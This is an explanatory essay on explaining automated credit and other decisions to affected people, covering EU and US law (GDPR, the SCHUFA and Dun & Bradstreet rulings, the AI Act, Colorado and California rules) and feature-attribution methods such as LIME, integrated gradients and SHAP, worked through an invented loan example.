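# Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect: what the law asks, what the methods deliver and what companies do

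## Automated decisions and what there is to explain about them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or determines in practice, without meaningful human involvement. Banks refuse small loans this way, ride-hailing companies block drivers' accounts and online platforms remove posts. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) adds recruitment, healthcare triage and predictive policing. Laws in Europe and the United States require companies to explain many such decisions to the people affected, and a branch of computer science called explainable AI develops methods for doing so. What an explanation should contain is less clear than the laws or the methods might suggest.

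Automated decisions vary in how much a human is involved. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which covers workshops with 13 banks, reports that credit-scoring software mostly supported a human who made the decision, although banks often automated decisions on small retail loans. The banks also meant different things by a "human in the loop". In some cases, the human only explained the decision to a customer who asked. A refusal handled this way is still automated, because the human had no part in making it.

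### From a file to a yes or no

A bank considering a loan wants to know whether the applicant will repay. It can't observe that in advance, so it works from what it can record. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) breaks the process into steps. The bank starts with features, which are recorded items about the applicant such as income or missed payments. A model fitted to past borrowers' histories turns these features into a score, often an estimated probability of repayment. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or no.

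Data alone cannot determine where the threshold belongs. Suppose a lender earns €100 on every loan that a borrower repays and loses €900 on every default. It breaks even when nine borrowers in ten repay, so if it cares only about profit, it will approve anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 90%. A lender that wants to grow quickly might accept 85%. *CADENCE* (2026) tests a cash-flow forecasting method on real applications to the business lender Slope. It measures the trade-off between approvals and losses by how many more applicants the lender could approve at the same loss rate and how much loss it could avoid at the same approval rate. Freiesleben and colleagues call the choice of threshold an ethical one, since a stricter threshold turns away more people who would have repaid.

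They also distinguish three decisions that would ideally be the same. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let *τ* be the threshold.

- The normatively correct decision equals *y*: the lender approves exactly those who would repay. ("Normatively" refers to the lender's own aims, which may or may not be good ones.)
- The epistemically correct decision approves when *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *p*(*x*) is the true probability of repayment for people with features *x*.
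- The actual decision approves when *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* the features as they stand in the lender's file.

A decision can differ from the epistemically correct one either because the model's estimate is off or because the applicant's file is wrong. A lender that avoids both mistakes will still misjudge some people, because an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying may lose her job next month and default.

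### Ana's refusal

A small invented example makes all this easier to follow. A lender looks at two features only, whether the applicant has a steady job and whether her debt is low or high, and gives one of four scores:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 90 | 60 |
| No steady job | 50 | 40 |

It approves scores of 60 or more. Ana has no steady job and high debt. She scores 40, and the lender refuses her.

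The effect of each feature depends on the other. A steady job adds 40 points for an applicant with low debt (from 50 to 90) but 20 for one with high debt (from 40 to 60). Low debt adds 30 points for an applicant with a steady job and 10 for one without.

### The models in use

Real models are usually larger. The simplest common kind is the points table, or scorecard, in which every item earns a fixed number of points and the score is the sum. Ana's lender doesn't quite use one, because in a points table a steady job would earn the same points whatever the applicant owed. A customer can check a points table by hand, so it is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation.

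A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score or a decision. Douglas points out that a lender can trace each step from income and credit history to the outcome and explain it to the applicant, but only while the tree stays small. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. In the "boosted" variety, the training procedure fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. No one can follow the sum of several hundred trees in their head, even though each tree is readable by itself. Ensembles are nonetheless widely used in lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) calls boosted ones the "de facto standard". Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the 13 banks in the ECB workshops relied mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring, but they warn against generalising from so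 small a sample.

A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. Training sets the weights, of which there may be millions. Transformers, the design behind chatbots, are neural networks that handle sequences, so a lender can feed in a customer's history event by event instead of summarising it. The pay-later company Affirm now runs such a model at US checkouts, and PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026) describes how it uses the order and timing of events in a credit history. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) presents nuFormer, a transformer that predicts default from transaction data, and reports its deployment to more than 100 million users. With such models it isn't obvious what to call a feature, because the spacing of forty card payments can't be put into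 a short phrase for a letter the way "no steady job" can.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* found that newer, pre-trained networks were only slightly better than boosted ensembles at predicting default. The best networks reached an AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for the best ensemble. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so even the best model put nearly one such pair in four in the wrong order.

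Finally, a company can use a language model to write a recommendation or a verdict. None of the 13 banks used generative AI for credit scoring in 2025; they cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. But PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat language models, and agents that carry out whole sequences of decisions, as decision-making systems on a par with the older kinds.

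### Three sources of opacity

Most people who receive an automated refusal have little idea how the decision was made. Jenna Burrell traced this opacity to three sources in a 2016 article, which Besold and Uckelman (2018) summarise in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. The first is secrecy, when a company or state agency keeps the workings of its system to itself. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is the way the model computes. Machine learning optimises over many dimensions at once, and the result need not resemble reasoning that a person could follow, even one who has the code and can read it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this "cognitive mismatch". In neural networks, the training process is also hard to understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) attributes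 this partly to sensitive dependence on initial conditions, where small differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

Burrell separated the sources of opacity because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same separation to AI governance. Ana's lender could end the secrecy by publishing its table, and a sentence or two of plain language would make up for any lack of technical knowledge. The model's computation is easy to follow because the model has only four cells. This small example is useful because it rules out complexity as the reason when an explanation leaves out something Ana needs.

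Companies defend secrecy mainly by arguing that disclosure would give away trade secrets or help applicants game the system. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both worries can be genuine but deny that anyone should take them at face value, since a company that hides its model may also be hiding bias or shoddy work. They define gaming narrowly, as socially undesirable behaviour that wins people outcomes they don't merit. By that definition, Ana games the lender if she falsely lists a friend's firm as her employer, but not if she learns that a steady job counts and finds one. They also think people overstate technical opacity, because a company can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, such as its error rates and how they differ between groups. Publishing error rates exposes no trade secret and helps nobody cheat, and it seems a sensible way to catch a bad system, though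 it wouldn't explain Ana's own 40.

### Four meanings of "explain"

Suppose the lender is willing to talk, and Ana asks why it refused her. Besold and Uckelman, a computer scientist and a philosopher, show with a homelier question how much room "why" leaves. Why is that car red? Because it reflects light of a certain wavelength, because someone painted it red, because the dealer had no other colour in stock. All of these may be true, and which of them explains anything depends on what the asker wants to do with the answer. "The algorithm returned a no" may also be true, and they compare it to telling a child "because I said so". Ana could have any of these questions in mind:

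1. How does the system work in general?
2. What moved her score?
3. What would have changed the outcome?
4. Was the decision justified?

Professionals confuse them too. Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but the ECB found that they did not share an understanding of what explainability means in practice. Some could name the risk factors behind an output but could not describe the decision process in detail.

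The table and the cut-off at 60 explain how the system works in general, without referring to Ana's case. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) calls this a global explanation and gives the example of a lender that grants a loan to every applicant with an income above €100,000. A company can publish a global explanation before anyone applies. Applicants can work out their own result from it if the rule is as simple as Ana's lender's, but with a large model they learn only roughly what kinds of factors count.

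A local explanation describes what moved one person's score. The usual tool is feature attribution, which estimates how much each feature raised or lowered one output. Its best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. In the loan example of Fresz and colleagues, a short time in employment counts most heavily against the applicant, and an income of €75,000 counts most strongly in favour. Such an attribution is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method generates it after the model has produced its output. It can therefore be wrong about the model. An explanation that correctly reports what the model did is called faithful. Besold and Uckelman hold that a practical explanation needs only approximate truth. That standard is reasonable for teaching atomic structure with an outdated model of the atom, but poor for a letter to somebody who is deciding whether to appeal.

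Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the outcome. With a steady job and the same debt, Ana would have scored 60 and received the loan. If she had instead cleared her debt, she would have scored 50 and still been refused. Debt affects the score but never changes this lender's decision, because applicants with a steady job pass at either level of debt and applicants without one fail at either. A letter that gave high debt as one reason for Ana's low score would be accurate, but if she spent the next year paying it off, she would be refused again.

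People use counterfactuals to seek recourse or to contest a decision. Recourse means steps a person can take to get a different decision in future, while contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and that the company should reverse it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as forward-looking and contesting as backward-looking. Freiesleben and colleagues add that a person who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct, while a person who contests it does not. "Find a steady job" is helpful advice to someone who lacks one, but if Ana already has one and the lender's file is out of date, she needs the lender to correct the file.

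That possibility raises the question of whether the decision was justified. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), following earlier work by Henin and Le Métayer and by Tajouri and colleagues, distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. The lender's table explains the refusal but does not justify it. Validating the refusal would mean establishing that it was correct and rested on accurate data and legitimate grounds. Someone would have to check whether Ana has no steady job, whether people in her position default more often, whether the lender may use employment this way, and why the cut-off is 60 and not 40.

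Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, for the case in favour of using a model at all. Part of that case is the model's reliability, which experts can establish without looking inside it, by checking its record on people whose outcomes they know. On their account, developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is reliable, but a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself. They note that one philosopher, Dishaw, disagrees and thinks a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. Ana needs a justification in Dishaw's sense, since a model can do well over thousands of borrowers and still refuse one of them because of an out-of-date entry in a file. She can't challenge the entry unless she knows it exists, and, as *Record Sufficiency* notes, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the decision-maker never recorded.

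## What the law requires a company to explain

If Ana lives in the European Union, most of what she can demand from the lender comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data there since 2018. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people certain things when it obtains their data, from them or from someone else. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information later, along with a copy of the data. If the company makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 regulates, all three articles require it to disclose this, to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to describe the significance and expected consequences for the person.

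Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

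That list of safeguards doesn't include an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision. It says that the person should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create an obligation by itself.

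### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR requires companies to explain how a system works, but not how it reached a particular decision. A company has to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so that information can only be about the system. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which lie in the future, so they concluded that it also covers only the system. The drafting history supported them, because the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text mentions it only in a non-binding recital.

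Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it, usually someone without technical training, can understand it and use it, for example to contest the decision. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so a person who has her own data and a complete account of the model can work out why she got her result.

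They are right about a rule as simple as the one Ana's lender used. But when a company describes a tree ensemble briefly enough for people to read, it leaves out the steps a person would need to work out her own result. So for large models, it still mattered whether the law required companies to explain individual decisions.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone, and companies could try to avoid it by splitting the work. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to make their payments and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the number and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA.

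In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (Case C-634/21) that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the company that buys the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and a bank using the score couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

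The ruling bears on the "human in the loop" arrangements that banks described to the ECB. Article 22 still applies when a loan officer simply follows the score. The Court didn't define "strongly", though. In the German case, a low score led to refusal nearly every time, according to the national court. A bank that weighs the score against an interview and six months of account statements might still argue that its officer made the decision.

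### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company must say in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (Case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and CK asked why she had been refused.

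The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind CK's score. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that the information was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found this explanation insufficient. CK then tried to enforce the ruling, but the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, decided that the company had done enough, even though Dun & Bradstreet had told her nothing more since the judgment.

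Her next court, the Administrative Court in Vienna, appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient answer would contain. His list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

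He also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true. The information CK had received showed her credit standing to be very good, yet the operator had turned her down as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was false and asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to enough information to check it.

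In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both the mechanism and its result in the person's case. Its main argument was that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. This settles the 2017 dispute largely in favour of Selbst and Powles, who had also derived the right from what people need it for.

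The Court then ruled that a company can't comply by sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the process, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. Under the judgment, the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

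For profiling like CK's, the Court said the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that would lead Ana to look for a steady job rather than pay off her debt. The Court did not require this kind of explanation, so a company may well satisfy the ruling in another way.

The judgment gives CK a right to a true explanation but less help in checking whether the one she gets is true. The words "actually applied" rule out an invented account, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its actual assessment differed from the more favourable one it had sent her. She can also use her right of access to see her real credit profile and check its data. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, which included other people's scores that would have let her test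 the explanation herself. She will usually have to rely on a regulator or a judge to find out whether it is true.

### What happens when the company pleads a trade secret

Under Austrian law, a person generally had no right of access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because EU law requires the competing interests to be balanced case by case, and a member state can't fix the outcome in advance.

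Instead, it laid down a procedure for companies that believe an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data. The company must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know and decides whether she may see all of it or only part. According to the GDPR's preamble, the result "should not be a refusal to provide all information". The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so the company's rivals shouldn't learn anything from the process.

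This partly addresses Cofone and Strandburg's worry that companies use secrecy to cover shoddy work, because someone outside the company now examines the claim. But the person has to start a dispute and may wait years for the outcome, which few people would do for a phone contract. The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case more than five years after an Austrian court first decided in her favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

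### Two newer European rights

The GDPR right to an explanation depends on Article 22, so it's weakest where a human makes the decision with a model's help. Newer EU laws go further. Some cover a single industry. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons for removing a post, and the Platform Work Directive lets drivers and couriers ask for an explanation of decisions about their accounts. Two others are relevant to a refused loan.

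The rules of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) took effect on 20 November 2026 through national implementing laws and cover most consumer loans up to €100,000. Article 18(8) lets a borrower ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her, where applicable, that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

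The other is Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) then entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

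Article 86 covers a broader range of decisions than the directive but gives no right to a review. A job applicant can use it even if a recruiter made the final choice, and the recruiter must explain the main elements of that choice as well as the software's part in it. The article does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so a borrower like Ana would normally rely on the directive and the GDPR. Its main use is likely to be in fields such as hiring, where a person makes the decision and the GDPR right may not apply.

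Article 86 formally already applies, but it's harder to say when anyone can use it. The AI Act applied in general from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union amended the Act to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the uses affected. Article 86 is in another chapter, and the amendment left it unchanged. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also treats it as the start date for every provision that the amendment did not postpone.

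In practice, this right to an explanation probably can't help anyone yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is in Article 6, which belongs to the postponed Section 1. It would be odd if a person could demand an explanation of a high-risk system when no system legally counted as one, though a lawyer could argue that the list in Annex III is enough by itself. It is safer to assume that people can use the right from 2 December 2027.

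Even then, many systems will be exempt. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market by that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On this wording, a recruitment agency could install a system in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

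The same amendment changes only the AI Act and two product-safety laws, one on aviation and one on machinery, so it does not change Article 22 of the GDPR. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* describes a separate package that would amend the GDPR, which the European Commission presented in November 2025. Its most relevant change would let a company treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would widen the use of automated decisions but keep the duty to provide meaningful information about them. The package has no legal effect unless the Parliament and the Council adopt it.

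### Colorado

In the United States, federal law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Broader state rules on automated decisions are due to take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the Colorado law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the date for both states.

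The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. It applies even when software doesn't make the decision alone, as long as the software's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it plays more than a trivial part and affects the outcome. The law excludes content moderation, and it covers work only if that work creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which seems to leave out a driver who works as an independent contractor.

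A company must give notice before it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out what types of data it used and where they came from, and how to exercise their rights. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. Scores and predictions are exempt from correction, so Ana can have her lender correct a mistake about her employment, but she has no right to have the 40 corrected.

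The statute does not require the company to give the reasons for its decision. The legislature left the details of the disclosure to the state's attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft of those rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August and would require much more than the statute does. A company would have to give the principal reasons for the outcome, specifically and accurately. If it relied on a score, it would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A company that "is not able to accurately explain" the principal reasons would be breaking the law, even if its model was too complex to explain.

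The August draft also required a company to disclose any fact about a person that led to automatic refusal under its standards or practices, such as a credit score of 580. Suppose a Colorado landlord used the same table as Ana's lender. (The example uses a landlord because a lender could largely rely on the reasons it already sends under federal law.) The landlord has no written rule against people without steady jobs, but would refuse all of them by applying the table and the cut-off. The landlord can discover this by checking four cells, whereas a company using a large model may refuse every applicant who has a certain feature and never notice.

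The draft set a much lower standard for what counts as a specific reason. One of its examples of a sufficient statement is that the outcome was based on the applicant's "credit score and length of employment". Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the revised draft of 6 October, explains the problem with such statements in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record, question whether the employer applied the requirement properly, or dispute what it inferred from her experience. Under the August standard, the landlord could give Ana's debt as a reason alongside her employment, even though the debt made no difference to the outcome.

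Business groups object that the rules demand too much. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's case against the October draft, which presumes that a system influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also covers a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. It does cover such reviewers, but the company can rebut it with evidence of independent review, which only the company is likely to have. Without the presumption, an applicant would have to prove what the decision-maker was thinking.

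The Chamber also wants to let companies name only categories of data sources, such as "public records", whereas the draft requires them to name each broker, court or employer. The Chamber says full tracing is unworkable for companies with long chains of suppliers. But a person with a wrong entry in her file needs to know which source it came from. The Chamber's third request is to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as a cut-off for eligibility. Depending on the state's wording, this could exempt a lender's points table, although a points table is about the easiest kind of model to explain.

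Colorado is more lenient than the EU on trade secrets. A company may withhold a trade secret without first showing it to a regulator or a court, as long as it tells the consumer that it is withholding something. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, so a person who suspects that the claim of secrecy is a pretext can complain but can't sue.

### California

California's rules come under the state's general privacy law and apply to fewer companies and fewer systems than Colorado's. They cover a business only if it earns roughly $28 million a year, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or makes more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Colorado has no such thresholds. California's privacy law also exempts data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law, so the rules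 don't apply to many loan decisions. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026), Colorado's rules are likely to have wider influence because they cover data that California exempts.

In California the software must also "substantially replace" human decision-making for the rules to apply. A company is exempt if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. An employee who clicks "approve" on every recommendation would not meet this standard. But a company with competent reviewers has no obligations under these rules, even if the reviewers nearly always agree with the software. In Colorado the same company would probably have to make the disclosures.

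Where California's rules apply, a person learns more before the decision than she would in Colorado. The notice must describe the categories of personal information that affect the output, how the business uses that output, what a human contributes and what happens to people who opt out. After the decision, she can ask how the system processed her information, including the parameters and her own output, and how the business used that output to reach the decision. The business must also offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a human who can overturn it, with some exceptions, including one for some hiring and admission tools.

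### Accuracy without a test

None of these laws prescribes a technical method, so a company may use SHAP, a counterfactual or a sentence that an employee wrote after reading the file. The Court of Justice requires the principles "actually applied", and the Colorado draft requires accurate reasons, so under both an explanation has to be faithful. But neither specifies how closely an explanation must match the model, how to measure the match, or who should measure it before the letter goes out. This hardly matters for Ana's lender, because any employee can compare the letter with the table. A lender that runs a tree ensemble, however, has to choose a method for extracting reasons and decide for itself whether they are accurate.

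The table compares what the laws require. The Colorado entries come from the statute except where marked. The last column covers anything a person could use to argue that a decision was wrong. Under most of the laws, people get a procedure and access to their data, but they have to find the error themselves.

| | Notice | General logic | Specific reasons | What would change the outcome | Grounds to contest |
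|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes: the principles actually applied to the person's data | Suggested by the Court of Justice as one way to comply | Access to data and correction; right to contest in contract and consent cases |
| AI Act, Article 86 (probably usable from December 2027) | Not in this article | Role of the AI system | Main elements of the decision | No | No right to a review |
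| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Yes | Logic and risks of the processing | Explanation of the credit assessment | No | Right to state a view and request a review |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Yes | Role of the system; types and sources of data | August draft rules: principal reasons, specific and accurate | August draft rules: only what information was missing | Correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable |
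| California (from January 2027) | Yes, in detail | Yes | How the system processed the person's data, with her output | No | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |

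## Feature attribution: what the methods calculate

Feature attribution is the usual method for extracting reasons from a large model. Attribution methods change the inputs and record the effect on the output. They differ in which changes they make and how they combine the results into a share for each feature. Even with a table of four cells, these differences can change the reasons Ana receives.

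### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the person's record. Each copy keeps some features and replaces the others.
2. Run the model on every copy.
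3. Give more weight to the copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. Its weights are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where *L* = Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

Here *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered copy of the input, and *z′* is a list of zeros and ones recording which features that copy keeps. *π*(*z*) is the copy's weight, and the sum runs over all the copies. The penalty *Ω*(*g*) grows with the complexity of *g*, to keep the explanation short.

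With two features, Ana's record has only four versions. Her own scores 40. Changing "no steady job" to "steady job" raises the score to 60, changing "high debt" to "low debt" raises it to 50, and making both changes raises it to 90. If LIME counts all four versions equally, the best-fitting sum takes off 30 points for the lack of a steady job and 20 for high debt. But LIME is supposed to give more weight to versions closer to Ana's actual record. If each change cuts a version's weight to a quarter, the deductions become 24 and 14, which add up to 38, although Ana scores 50 points less than the version with both changes. Someone has to choose how fast the weight falls, and nothing in Ana's case determines the right choice.

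LIME is useful for finding mistakes in models. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

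LIME's developers also acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even for cases close to the person's, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and reporting the result, which would be a sensible addition to any letter based on LIME. LIME also usually draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different explanations. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list this instability among five recurring problems that later versions have tried to fix.

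### Gradients

Developers of neural networks can often use slopes instead. The gradient of a model tells them how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Ana's table has no slopes, but a smooth formula can reproduce it:

score = 90 − 40*j* − 30*d* + 20*jd*

The variable *j* is 0 for a steady job and 1 for none, *d* is 0 for low debt and 1 for high, and both can take values in between. At Ana's position (*j* = 1, *d* = 1), the slope is −20 for the job and −10 for debt. These slopes apply to small changes from where she is now. They add up to 30 points, which is less than the full gap between her and the top cell.

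Integrated gradients, a refinement, covers the whole gap. It starts from a reference record *x′*, moves in a straight line to the person's record *x*, and averages the slopes on the way. The share of feature *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

where *α* runs from 0 at the reference record to 1 at the person's. On the way from the top cell to Ana, the slope for the job goes from −40 to −20 and averages −30. The slope for debt goes from −30 to −10 and averages −20. Together they make up the 50 points.

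However, the method needs a model whose output changes gradually with its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that it doesn't apply to tree ensembles, whose output moves in steps. That rules it out for the boosted tree ensembles that many lenders use.

### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) works with any model, including trees. It adapts a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain or cost among the players of a game. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players and the model's output as the thing to divide.

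The calculation needs a reference point, which is the person or population with which it compares the individual. Suppose the lender compares Ana with an applicant who has a steady job and low debt and therefore scores 90. It turns that applicant into Ana one feature at a time and notes how many points each change costs. There are two possible orders:

- Job first: the score falls from 90 to 50, which costs 40 points. The change in debt then takes it from 50 to 40 and costs 10.
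- Debt first: the score falls from 90 to 60, which costs 30 points. The change in job then takes it from 60 to 40 and costs 20.

The SHAP value of a feature is its average over the orders. The job accounts for (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points and debt for (10 + 30) / 2 = 20. The general formula is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! · (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

and its symbols have these meanings:

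- *φᵢ* is the SHAP value of feature *i*, and *F* is the set of all features.
- *S* is a set of features that does not contain *i*. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- |*S*| and |*F*| are the numbers of features in the two sets, and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* (with 0! = 1).
- *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the person's values and the rest come from the reference point.

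The first bracket is the proportion of switching orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. With two features, this proportion is always one half. The second bracket is the effect of switching *i* to the person's value after the features in *S* have been switched. The formula gives Ana −30 for the job and −20 for debt, both negative because they lower her score.

SHAP values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its output for the reference point. In any one order, the steps lead from the reference point to the person, so the changes in output add up to the whole difference, and averaging over orders doesn't change that total. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

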